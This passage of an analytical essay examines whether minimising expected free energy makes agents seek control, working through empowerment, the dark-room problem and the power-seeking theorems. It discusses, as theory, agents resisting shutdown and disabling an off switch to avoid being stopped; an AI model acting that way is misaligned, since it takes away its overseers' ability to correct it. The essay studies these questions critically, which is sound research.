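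The paper's main aim is to derive four published forms of expected free energy from a single definition. All four can be recovered if the definition measures risk over observations, as in the incubator example, but nobody has yet justified that definition rigorously. A definition that measures risk over hidden states, which for the keeper would mean the eggs themselves, has a justification, but only two of the four forms follow from it. That justification assumes that the agent aims to reach its preferred states at some future time, so it cannot show that a persisting system must have any such aim.

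Recovering all four forms also requires assuming that observations depend on hidden states in the same way in the preferred future as in the predicted one. This limits what an agent can consistently prefer. Even if the eggs were certain to be warm, the faulty thermometer would read "warm" only 60% of the time, so no preference about the eggs could imply a preference for that reading 80% of the time. With this thermometer, the preferred frequency of "warm" readings must lie between 40% and 60%. Champion and colleagues use the same numbers in an abstract example, where solving for the preferred states gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1.

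Most working agents avoid the conflict by having only one kind of preference, but the choice of kind can change what they do. Suppose the keeper wants the eggs to be warm with probability 0.8, in which case the faulty thermometer would read "warm" 56% of the time. Her risk is 0.223 if she measures it over the eggs and only 0.007 if she measures it over the readings. In the second case she would have little reason to turn up the heat.

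### Writing planning into the model

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, bring planning back under variational free energy by adding a preference distribution and three "epistemic priors" to an agent's generative model. These priors give extra weight to plans that keep many future states open, to states with predictable observations, and to observations that would teach the agent about fixed unknowns. Minimising the variational free energy of this enlarged model is then the same as minimising expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs. The researchers state that they constructed the priors to produce this result.

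They tested the effect in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue off to the side that showed which arm held it. Across 200 runs, the agent with the epistemic priors always visited the cue and found the reward. Two versions without those priors never visited the cue, and they found the reward 48% and 52% of the time.

In a larger grid world, where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, the epistemic priors made no difference to success. The agent with them succeeded in 89% of runs, and so did one with only a correction to stop it from counting on lucky outcomes. An agent with neither succeeded in 4%. All of these agents minimised some form of variational free energy with a goal written into the model, so that evidently isn't enough to make an agent curious, or even competent at planning.

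*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) similarly describes planning as emerging "by placing priors over paths to minimise expected free energy". An animal may well have inherited such priors from ancestors that survived by looking ahead. In that case, its evolutionary history explains why it plans, rather than the mere fact that it persists.

### Which things plan

Friston and colleagues do not hold that everything with a boundary plans. They use the word "particle" for any bounded thing, however large, and distinguish several kinds:

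| Kind of particle | Definition |
|---|---|
| Inert | Has no active states, so its inside cannot affect its surroundings |
| Active | Has active states |
| Conservative | Is active, and noise has a negligible effect on its own states |
| Strange | Is conservative, and its active states do not directly affect its internal states |

They say that the inside of an inert particle may or may not minimise free energy, and that no outside observer could ever find out. They compare the behaviour of conservative particles to a thermostat's. A strange particle has to infer its own actions from what it senses, much as a person knows where her hand has gone by seeing and feeling it. They speak of planning only for strange particles.

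Link 2 therefore greatly narrows the claim about "all persisting systems". It excludes inert things and things small enough for noise to push them around. A pebble is a less clear case, because one that absorbs heat by day and warms the air at night arguably has active states in the formal sense, though nobody would say that it acts. Lasting a long time doesn't help a thing qualify as strange, since a granite boulder outlasts any animal and doesn't qualify.

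Even the category of strange particles may be too broad, because its definition specifies which states influence which others and doesn't require a particle to compare possible futures. For example, a simple heating controller opens a valve further as the room cools. The valve affects the controller's internal state only through the room's temperature, so the controller seems to have the required structure if its noise is negligible. Friston and colleagues say that strange particles "look as if" they infer their own actions. Someone could describe the controller that way too, although it doesn't represent the future.

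### How far ahead to look

When an agent does plan, expected free energy does not determine its planning horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* explains that an agent extends its plans by adding up the scores of successive actions, but this rule does not determine where the sum should stop. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley assume a finite horizon to avoid infinite sums. Nuijten and colleagues chose four steps for the T-shaped maze and twenty for the grid world. Computing power limits the horizon in practice because, as Champion and colleagues note, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon. An agent with four possible actions at each step has 256 plans of four steps and about 1.1 trillion plans of twenty.

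A planner's behavior also depends on whether it expects to react to what it finds. Nuijten and colleagues tested this in a second maze, with a horizon of three steps, where moves could go wrong at random. An agent that scored fixed sequences of actions visited the cue in only 66% of runs, because a fixed sequence can't change in response to what the cue reveals. Two agents that accounted for their own later reactions visited it in every run.

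The horizon can decide whether an agent gathers resources at all. Imagine a woman in a cabin with enough dry wood for one night. She can burn it tonight and be cold every night afterwards, or spend tonight outside cutting wood and be warm from then on. As in the example of the coat, she gives "warm" a probability of 0.95 and "cold" 0.05. Neither plan would teach her anything, so her expected free energy is simply the total surprisal over the nights she considers:

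| Nights considered | Stay in tonight | Cut wood tonight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 2.996 |
| 2 | 3.047 | 3.047 |
| 3 | 6.043 | 3.098 |
| 10 | 27.013 | 3.457 |

Her preferences are the same in every row, but she stays in if she considers only tonight and goes out for fuel if she considers three nights or more. Like the woman who considers only tonight, a thermostat responds to the present temperature and will never insulate the roof. A householder who plans twenty winters ahead might insulate the roof, buy a piece of woodland and go to court to keep it. On an ordinary evening, the thermostat and the householder may hold the room at 18 degrees equally well.

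Even with a longer horizon, the woman wants only a limited amount of wood. If she considers ten nights, she needs enough for the nine after tonight. As long as none of it can rot or go missing, extra wood does not change her expected free energy.

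## Is minimising expected free energy the same as seeking control?

The woman in the cabin wants only enough wood to keep warm at night. Link 3 of the argument is the stronger claim that planning to minimise later surprisal means gaining control. Testing this claim requires a definition of control that doesn't mention surprise. Empowerment is the usual choice because it can be defined without a goal, and several writers have claimed that expected free energy includes it.

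### Control as the capacity of a channel

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who defined empowerment in 2005, treated an agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. A sequence of actions goes in, and some time later an observation comes out. Engineers rate a channel by its capacity, the most information that its input can carry about its output. In Kiefer's notation, slightly simplified,

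Empowerment = max over P(A) of I(A; O)

where A is the sequence of actions, O is the later observation and I is the mutual information between them. The surroundings fix how likely each observation is after each sequence. The maximum runs over every possible way of distributing the actions, P(A), including ways in which the agent would never act.

Mutual information is the variety of the observations minus whatever variety remains for someone who knows the actions:

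I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

Suppose two buttons open two doors, but each button opens the wrong door one time in ten. Pressing the buttons equally often makes both doors equally likely to open, which gives the outcome one bit of variety. The faults account for 0.469 bits of that, which leaves an empowerment of 0.531 bits.

According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), an agent with perfectly reliable controls that can bring about any of N distinguishable outcomes has log₂ N bits of empowerment. This number depends on both the agent and its surroundings, and on how finely and how far ahead one measures. A helmsman who turns the wheel of a large ship has almost no empowerment over its heading one second later, but plenty a minute later.

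An agent that seeks empowerment goes wherever this capacity is largest. It might walk to a crossroads and stay there indefinitely, because empowerment depends on how many roads it could take, not on whether it takes one.

### Kiefer's derivation

Kiefer connects empowerment to expected free energy from both directions. Starting from expected free energy, he removes the preferences, which leaves only the term that subtracts information gain. An agent that minimises this term makes its observations as informative as possible about hidden states. Since actions influence hidden states, and hidden states produce observations, he concludes that the agent in effect maximises the information between its actions and its observations.

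The incubator example shows a gap in this step. The keeper learns a great deal about the eggs from the good thermometer, far more than she would from the faulty one. But choosing between them gives her no control, because her choice carries no information about what she will read.

In the other direction, Kiefer starts with the mutual information between a plan and the final observation, reverses its sign and expands it until it resembles a free energy. The result is ambiguity minus the information that the plan carries about the final hidden state. An agent that lowers this quantity seeks clear observations, and it also seeks states that its plan determines. Kiefer interprets these tendencies as drives for knowledge and control.

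Kiefer begins this expansion by mistakenly writing the mutual information as H(π) − H(o | π), the variety of plans minus the unpredictability of the observation given the plan. The first term should be the variety of observations, according to the standard identities he lists correctly earlier in the paper. If an agent presses four buttons equally often and they all open the same door, the mistaken formula gives two bits, but the correct answer is zero.

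With the correct identity, and as long as plans affect observations only through hidden states, the expansion gives

Mutual information = variety of observations − ambiguity − information gain

Low ambiguity counts in favour of a plan here, as it does in expected free energy. But information gain, which expected free energy rewards, counts against a plan, because an observation that teaches an agent something about the world is one the agent could not have predicted from its own plan.

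Curiosity may still lead to control later. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper about measuring agency in AI systems, argues that exploring raises an agent's empowerment, so designers need not add empowerment as a separate objective. For example, suppose an agent has two unlabelled buttons, each wired to a different door. The agent considers both possible wirings equally likely, so by its own beliefs it has no empowerment. Pressing one button reveals the wiring and gives the agent one bit of empowerment.

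This seems to me the wrong place to stop, however.

The buttons always had a capacity of one bit, and the agent gained only the knowledge of how to use it. Knowledge gives an agent more control only when it concerns something the agent can affect, so knowing the temperature of the eggs gives the keeper control only if she also has a heater. The paper adds that having preferences narrows the range of actions an agent would actually take and reduces its empowerment.

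### Two rooms

*Sophisticated Inference* (2020), by Friston, Da Costa and others, offers a more direct connection. Its appendix rearranges the free energy of an agent's beliefs about its plans and the states they lead to:

Free energy = risk − I(plan; final state)

The paper calls the subtracted term empowerment and concludes that empowerment is a special case of active inference "when we can ignore risk", meaning when all plans are equally risky. The term differs slightly from the 2005 measure because it uses the mix of plans the agent adopts rather than the best possible mix.

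Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms, each with four buttons. Every button in room A produces the same outcome, while each button in room B produces a different one. The agent always sees which outcome occurred, so there is no ambiguity and expected free energy equals risk. One agent assigns a preference of 0.7 to A's outcome and 0.075 to each of B's. Another assigns 0.2 to all five outcomes.

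| | Room A | Room B, one fixed button | Room B, even mixture of buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment available in the room | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Risk with a preference of 0.7 for A's outcome | 0.357 | 2.590 | 1.204 |
| Risk with flat preferences | 1.609 | 1.609 | 0.223 |

The agent that prefers A's outcome enters A and gives up two bits of control. The agent with flat preferences enters B and mixes its button presses. An empowerment seeker would enter B in both cases.

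The two bits of mutual information equal 1.386 in natural units. Subtracting this from the risk of a fixed button gives the risk of the mixture, so 2.590 becomes 1.204 and 1.609 becomes 0.223. In general, risk minus mutual information is the distance between the agent's overall mix of outcomes and the mix it prefers. Once the two mixes match, the free energy is zero and more control cannot lower it. If the agents could also choose their room at random, the one that prefers A's outcome would enter A 70% of the time and the one with flat preferences 20% of the time.

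Even with flat preferences, the agent favours B only if it scores the mixture as a single plan. Active inference agents usually score each sequence of actions separately. All eight buttons then score 1.609, and the agent has no reason to prefer either room. Adding the usual bonus for keeping a varied set of plans doesn't change this, since A has as many buttons as B. The formula in the appendix avoids this result by assuming a particular kind of steady state, in which uncertainty about which plan led to a final state is proportional to uncertainty about what the agent would observe there. Room A doesn't satisfy that assumption, because there is no uncertainty about what the agent would observe there, but the outcome doesn't reveal which button it pressed.

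Treating the mixture as one plan causes a different difficulty, because expected free energy then rewards the spread of outcomes regardless of what produces it. If B's buttons were replaced with a machine that picks one of the four outcomes at random, the agent would have no empowerment, but the risk with flat preferences would still be 0.223, the same as when the agent did the mixing itself.

The special case, in which every plan is equally risky, is also odd for a system that acts to persist, because plans that kill the agent are then no worse than plans that keep it alive. A few plans that all keep an animal fed and safe might be equally risky, and control could then break the tie. But if all the animal's plans were equally risky, it could not be acting to survive.

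### The dark room

Room A is a small version of the dark-room problem, an objection to explaining behaviour as the avoidance of surprise. Hardly anything surprising happens in a dark, silent room, so an animal that wanted only to avoid surprise should find one and never leave. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, which is written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

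Thornton, the information theorist, presents a dilemma. If a theorist may attribute any expectations to an animal, the theory fits everything the animal could do and is true by definition. If the animal has only the frequencies of its raw sensations to go on, the theory has definite content, but it predicts that animals will shut themselves away.

Friston replies that surprise exists only relative to a model. The dark room minimises H(s), the variability of sensations, but the free energy principle concerns H(s | m), their average surprisal under the animal's model. An animal whose model predicts a rich, changing environment finds the dark room surprising and leaves. Cave-dwelling species stay because their models predict darkness. Friston sums this up as "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist", and he compares this deliberate tautology to the one in natural selection, where the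 fit survive and the survivors are fit.

Others in the field give much the same answer. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* says that staying in the dark for a long time might suit a bat, but not a human. According to *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, agents "expect to explore" and would be surprised if they did not.

If this answer succeeds, the principle doesn't give link 3 the support it was supposed to. The cave-dweller and the explorer minimise the same quantity, as do the two agents outside rooms A and B. Their different preferences explain why one seeks control and the other doesn't. Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, makes the related complaint that the account is "a little bit too accommodating", since it is compatible with a very large range of lifestyles.

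In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) doubt that the answer explains anything. They argue that hunger won't drive a surprise-minimiser out of the room, because someone lying in the dark can predict that she will get hungrier and then die. Theorists therefore have to assume she also predicts that she doesn't stay in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone think such predictions are either false, because people don't make them, or trivially true, because adding a prediction in the same way would explain dancing or giving to charity.

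In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark respond that some predictions are usefully optimistic. An animal in a famine keeps predicting adequate blood sugar, and it forages to make the prediction come true. They argue that once a theorist has specified the organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This makes the theory testable, but whether an organism seeks power depends on what the theorist has specified. Minimising prediction error leads a limpet to cling to a rock and a usurper to seize a throne because their expectations differ.

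In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues rely on curiosity instead. An agent that minimises expected free energy over a long period will leave the room, because exploring now reduces uncertainty later. This gives the agent a reason to move other than its particular preferences. They describe the information term as arising naturally from the mathematics, although three of them had found in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that a more direct extension of free energy into the future lacks it. An agent that leaves a room out of curiosity may also want only to learn about its surroundings, just as birdwatchers go to great lengths to learn about birds without trying to control them.

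In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone complain that nobody has said whether surprise is to be minimised over a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. They also describe an improved version of the room, the "Homeostatic Room", which has a drip that supplies the right balance of salts, a thermostat, and equipment for every other bodily need. They say it ought to be ideal for a surprise-minimiser, yet people probably wouldn't stay.

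Their target is a theory of human psychology, but the room is also a useful test of link 3. An agent that prefers only a stable temperature, enough water and steady blood sugar would have all three in the room without influencing any of them. To seek control, it would have to want something the room doesn't provide or expect the equipment to fail. Sun and Firestone argue that optimistic predictions reintroduce desires under another name, since an ascetic's idea of a good day is solitary meditation rather than a feast. By the same reasoning, a theorist who wants a power-seeking agent has to build ambition into the model.

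### Expected free energy and instrumental convergence

In a 2022 forum post, Roman Leventov observes that active inference leaves the planning period open and suggests that it should be the agent's whole lifetime, which for an artificial agent might have no end. Expected free energy then grows without limit, but the agent can still make progress by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans better. Without explicitly adding ambition, Leventov concludes that minimising expected free energy is the same as instrumental convergence.

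A good plan and a bad one can both have an infinite total, so the total is a poor way to choose between them. Averaging over time solves this problem but weakens the argument. Once the woman in the cabin is warm every night, her average surprisal is as low as it can go. She could lower her expected free energy further only by learning, and only while there was something left to learn.

Expected free energy is also a different kind of thing from instrumental convergence, though Leventov equates them. It scores the plans of one agent with one preference distribution, whereas instrumental convergence is a thesis about agents with many different goals. To connect them, Leventov would have to show that the best plans under most preference distributions include the same means. Theorems about POWER are attempts at something of this kind for reward-maximising agents, but his post contains no such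 argument. He also leaves open whether advanced AI systems must be active inference agents.

A weaker version of his claim is sound. If an agent's preferred outcomes are under threat for a long time and it can protect them by gathering resources or skills, it will favour doing so when it plans far enough ahead. How much it gathers depends on the threat, its preferences, and what else would protect those outcomes.

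### Predictability without control

In a LessWrong post dated 22 February 2023, Jonas Hallgren gives a different argument. He divides the things that determine the future into those controlled by the agent and those controlled by the environment, and assumes the two shares add up to a fixed total. On this assumption, reducing uncertainty about the environment automatically increases the agent's share. In his chess example, Alice would reach the limit of power if she could read Bob's mind, because she could then predict every future position.

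But suppose Alice reads Bob's mind and learns that he has seen a forced checkmate in three moves. She can now predict the result of the game perfectly, but she can't change it. Hallgren's definition of control doesn't allow for this case, because he counts a variable as the agent's own if the agent can predict it almost completely, as people can with their hands. His definition would also imply that an astronomer who can predict an eclipse to the second controls the moon.

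Control can be measured as the mutual information between an agent's actions and the outcomes, H(O) − H(O | A). This is high when outcomes are predictable to someone who knows the agent's actions, which makes H(O | A) small, and also vary with those actions, which makes H(O) large. An eclipse is predictable, but the agent has no control over it because it happens whatever the agent does.

An agent that minimises surprise may even give up control for predictability. Suppose a tenant can choose between a flat where the landlord runs the heating, which works on 99% of nights, and one with her own stove, which warms the room on 80% of the nights when she lights it. The stove gives her 0.618 bits of empowerment over the warmth of the room, and the landlord's heating gives her none. If she prefers "warm" with probability 0.95, the average surprisal is 0.081 nats in the landlord's flat and 0.640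 nats with the stove. Even after the largest possible deduction for information, the stove's figure is 0.140 nats, which is still higher than the landlord's, so she takes the flat where she has no control over the heating.

People make similar exchanges in politics. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues, 2025) describes how simple "us versus them" stories greatly reduce uncertainty for those who accept them, often against their own long-term interests. The followers' world becomes more predictable, and whoever directs their attention gains power. The paper also proposes that powerful people can enter a self-reinforcing cycle, in which help from others gives them more options and less exposure to risk. That may well describe some leaders, but it can't describe everyone who reduces uncertainty, because the cycle needs followers.

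Hallgren is right that options are worth more under uncertainty. A chess player who has found a forced win needs only that line of play, while a player who can't yet tell good positions from bad ones benefits from keeping many moves available. This explains why some agents want options, but it implies that they seek power in response to uncertainty they can't remove by other means.

### Surprise minimisation as caution

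Wen (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* proposes building AI systems out of language models that follow active inference. Wen describes the drive to minimise surprise as a form of "natural" risk aversion, whereas reward-maximising agents may explore dangerously or exploit flaws in their reward. Wen also argues that this drive promotes corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction from people. The paper proposes experiments to test its safety claims but reports no results from them.

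Risk in active inference is distance from preferred outcomes, which need not be safe ones. An agent that gives high probability to familiar, harmless outcomes and very little to everything else has good reason to avoid drastic actions. But suppose an agent gives probability 0.95 to winning a fortune, 0.04 to ruin and 0.01 to staying as it is. It will bet everything on a fair coin, because the bet has an average surprisal of 1.635 and doing nothing has a surprisal of 4.605.

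The same difficulty arises when operators try to correct an agent. Wen notes that active inference agents act to resolve unexpected observations, but an agent can do this by changing either its beliefs or the world. If its preferences make finishing a task very probable, an order to stop is surprising, and disabling the off switch is one way to avoid the surprise. Wen's design relies instead on preferences that make obeying operators very probable, so that refusing would be surprising. Human values form the outermost layer of the design, and preferences are passed down from there to the agents within.

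## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Even if an agent's preferences decide whether it seeks control, agents with very different goals may still tend to make the same choices. The power-seeking theorems give conditions under which they do. The best known is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), and most later theorems and criticisms build on it.

### A map without rewards

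Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts to collect rewards. The model has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a probability that taking a given action in one state will lead to another. Each state has a reward. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and a discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. At a rate of 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining value for each step the agent waits.

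They then remove the rewards, which leaves only a map of where the agent can go. Their main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or shut down permanently, and it can never return to the start. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through once, and two further states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either of these. In the left room, it can stay only in the lower one, so an agent that likes the upper one best has to keep leaving it and returning.

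In this model, an option is a whole pattern of future visits to states. A policy's visit distribution records how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted. At a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that has shut down makes 10 discounted visits to the shutdown state, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. An agent in the lower left state can make 10 discounted visits there by staying put, or 5.26 there and 4.74 to the upper state by alternating. The policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward.

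### The POWER formula

POWER is an average of how well the agent could do:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, and V* is the value of the best policy for it, starting from state s. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't control which state it is already in. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step, which keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1.

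Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. At a discount rate of 0.9, the three-way choice then looks like this:

| State | What the agent can collect | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The reward of one state | 0.500 |
| Lower state, left room | The better of two rewards, but the upper one only every other step | 0.588 |
| Lower state, right room | The better of two rewards | 0.667 |

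One draw between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, and the larger of two draws averages 0.667. In the left room, an agent that prefers the upper state can spend only 52.6% of its discounted future there. It spends the other 47.4% in the lower state, which gives an average of 0.526 × 0.667 + 0.474 × 0.5 = 0.588.

An action "seeks" more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more of it. Unlike empowerment, POWER takes into account how good the reachable outcomes are. It can also overstate the power of an agent that doesn't know its surroundings. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. They offer a second version that uses the policies an agent would actually find.

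The values in the table depend on the uniform rewards. If only the shutdown state ever carried a reward, shutdown would have the greatest POWER. The claim that agents tend to go right therefore needs a definition of "tend" that doesn't depend on one convenient choice of rewards.

### What "most" means

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player has three possible outcomes: being killed by a nearby ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. A goal assigns these outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, and survival in the other four, because the player survives in two of the three outcomes.

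The six versions form the goal's orbit, the set of all its permutations. Turner and colleagues say that one action is optimal over another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour the first as favour the second. They compare this to a vote. Each permutation counts equally, even if nobody would ever build an agent with that goal, and a tie is enough for the first action to meet the definition.

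Suppose the reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other seven. Moving the 1 to each state in turn gives an orbit of eight reward functions. Going left is best in three of them, going right is best in three, and shutdown is best in one. In the eighth, the reward is in the starting state and makes no difference to the choice. This tie between left and right is consistent with the claim that most reward functions favour going right, because the claim allows ties within an orbit. The paper proves separately that the reverse claim is false, so in some other orbits more reward functions favour going right than going left.

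The result about left and right is Proposition 6.9. Suppose that everything the agent could do after one action has a counterpart among the things it could do after a second action, once some pairs of states are swapped. Then, at every discount rate, the second action tends to lead to more POWER and tends to be optimal. The POWER claim requires that the agent cannot return to its starting point after the first action. The optimality claim requires that the agent can reach the region each action leads to only by choosing that action. The right room meets the counterpart condition because an agent there can settle in the lower state or alternate, as in the left room, and can also settle in the upper state.

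The proof pairs reward functions. Swapping the rewards of the two rooms turns any reward function that makes going left better into one that makes going right better. No two reward functions have the same partner, so at least as many reward functions favor going right as favor going left.

This argument works only if every pattern of visits in the left room has an exact counterpart in the right room. If one pattern lacked a counterpart, the proposition would not apply, even if the right room had a thousand extra states. Turner and colleagues call these symmetries "hard-to-satisfy".

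### Shutdown and the long run

Theorem 6.13 relaxes the requirement by considering only long-run behaviour. It applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future (γ equals 1), so a temporary detour does not lower their score. That average depends only on the agent's recurrent state distribution, which is the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. If one set of these distributions contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with the other distributions worth choosing, then most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set.

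Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent could also stay forever somewhere else, then for most reward functions the best policy doesn't end in that state. Shutdown is such a state, and because nothing leads out of it, an agent can avoid ending there only by never entering it. This is the source of the widely repeated claim that optimal agents tend to resist being switched off. In Pac-Man, a player who escapes the ghost can reach thousands of long-run patterns, compared with one final state for a player who runs into it.

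In the eight-state example, suppose that rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution and the agent maximises its average reward. Shutdown is then best least often, but still for 23.5% of reward functions, compared with 29.4% for the left room and 47.1% for the right room.

The corollary also compares ending up in one state with ending up in any of many others, so it treats shutdown like any other single state where the agent could stay forever. A robot tends not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room, although it may well pass through. If a model contained one state in which the agent sat on a throne forever, most reward functions would also favour ending up elsewhere.

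It also fails at some discount rates. Suppose each state has a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and of 0 otherwise, and the agent must choose between shutdown and the left room. With any discounting, the room's entrance counts, so the agent gets the full reward on the left only if both the entrance and the lower state have a reward of 1. Shutdown is then strictly better 17.1% of the time and the left room 10.0%, with a tie in the remaining cases. Without discounting, the entrance no longer matters and the figures become 9.0% and 9.9%, so the left room is better slightly more often, as the corollary requires.

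The optimal action can also be one that leads to less POWER. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a position with a POWER of 0.75 and another to a position with 0.667, yet with uniformly distributed rewards the second action is optimal two thirds of the time. The second action gives faster access to two of the three final positions. The first action can lead to all three, but it is worth taking only if the agent is aiming for the third.

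Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and they write that these results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they also say that nobody yet formally understands when POWER-seeking agents disempower anyone else.

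### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument doesn't depend on agents being optimal. They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function or just a number. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting leads to the first set, some rearrangement of that setting leads to the second. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

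In the Pac-Man example with three outcomes, n is 2. For a program that sends the player into the ghost when someone types 1, and away from it when someone types any number from 2 to 6, n is 5. The theorem doesn't apply to a program that always sends the player into the ghost, because that program isn't retargetable.

This result is so general that it doesn't by itself show that a player seeks power. It requires no goals or planning, and it covers a player who picks outcomes at random, since two of the three outcomes involve surviving. In another example, from the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. If the player takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions in each orbit favour some other action as favour moving down. The same is true of moving up. A player who avoids moving down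 isn't seeking anything, so the connection with power must come from the extra premise that powerful positions lead to larger sets of outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli also caution that rewarding an agent in training doesn't ensure that it will pursue that reward afterwards. To address this, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. This set can be large. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training. When the coin was somewhere else, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

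The theorem concerns a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It applies when the agent will never again meet a state from its training, so that the training doesn't constrain the rewards ahead. Suppose one of the goals compatible with that training makes shutdown best. Shutdown gives its reward only once, whereas a state to which the agent can keep returning gives its reward on every visit. If these two states swap rewards, carrying on becomes better. With n such recurring states, and an agent patient enough for the repeated visits to count, at least n out of every n + 1 compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is at least 75% for three states and 99% for 99 states.

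One of Krakovna and Kramar's simplifying assumptions is that no reward is negative. This matters a good deal when survival means collecting rewards for longer. Suppose instead that every state, including shutdown, gives a reward of −1. At a discount rate of 0.9, carrying on forever gives a total of −10 and shutting down gives −1, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the rewards between states doesn't change this, because they are all the same.

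In 2016, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier theorem that deals with resources more directly. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) describes it in detail. Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions. The agent can move resources between regions, and its total utility is the sum of its utilities for each region. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that returns at least the resources put into it and sometimes more.

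If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. If the agent cares about the region, but the region's best and worst states differ in value by at most c, the same holds when the gain elsewhere exceeds c.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 1 to obtain energy and spend that energy turning a 0 into a 1 somewhere else. It always alters the region where humans live. If it values that region highly, it turns many of the bits there into 1s and burns the rest. Otherwise, it burns them all.

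Of all the theorems, this one comes closest to describing growing control over other things. But it assumes that the agent always wants more resources, because each extra 1 in a valued region adds to its utility. An agent like the woman in the cabin, who wanted only enough wood to keep warm, would soon stop using up other people's resources. Thorstad adds that the agent's designer also sets the weights and could give the human region a large one. The agent would then move resources into that region from elsewhere.

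### Tarsney's decision trees

Most of these results assume a reward that adds up over time. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney uses a more general model, in which agents move through a finite tree of choices and chance events until they reach a final outcome. The agents care only about that outcome, and they maximise its expected utility. Each strategy gives a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

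His "random agent" draws its utilities from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no assignment of utilities and gives complete indifference zero probability. He grades a ranking of positions by how this agent chooses between two of them. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it does so with probability 1. The condition must hold for every distribution of this kind.

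| Order | When one position ranks above another | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers all the other's lotteries and more | Strict |
| Interiority | The other's lotteries all lie strictly inside its range | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

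Someone with a bus pass and a bicycle is ahead by inclusion of someone with only a bus pass, because she has all the same options and at least one more. The bicycle is no use to her if the bus suits her better, so a random agent will not always prefer to have it. Interiority requires an improvement in every direction, which a large sum of money might come close to providing. When interiority holds, an agent can take the best lottery from the weaker position and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, whatever it wants.

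Relabelling extends the comparison to positions that offer different things, but it weakens the conclusion. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down offers a relabelled copy of it plus an extra lottery. Yet agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up, agents with the opposite preference go down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery doesn't make going down more likely, because it appeals only to agents that would have gone down without it.

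Tarsney argues that these orders capture much of the informal case for instrumental convergence. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and a living agent could produce roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival usually ranks above death. An agent can ignore free information, so having it never shrinks the range of available lotteries. A random agent will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance at a position that ranks higher by interiority.

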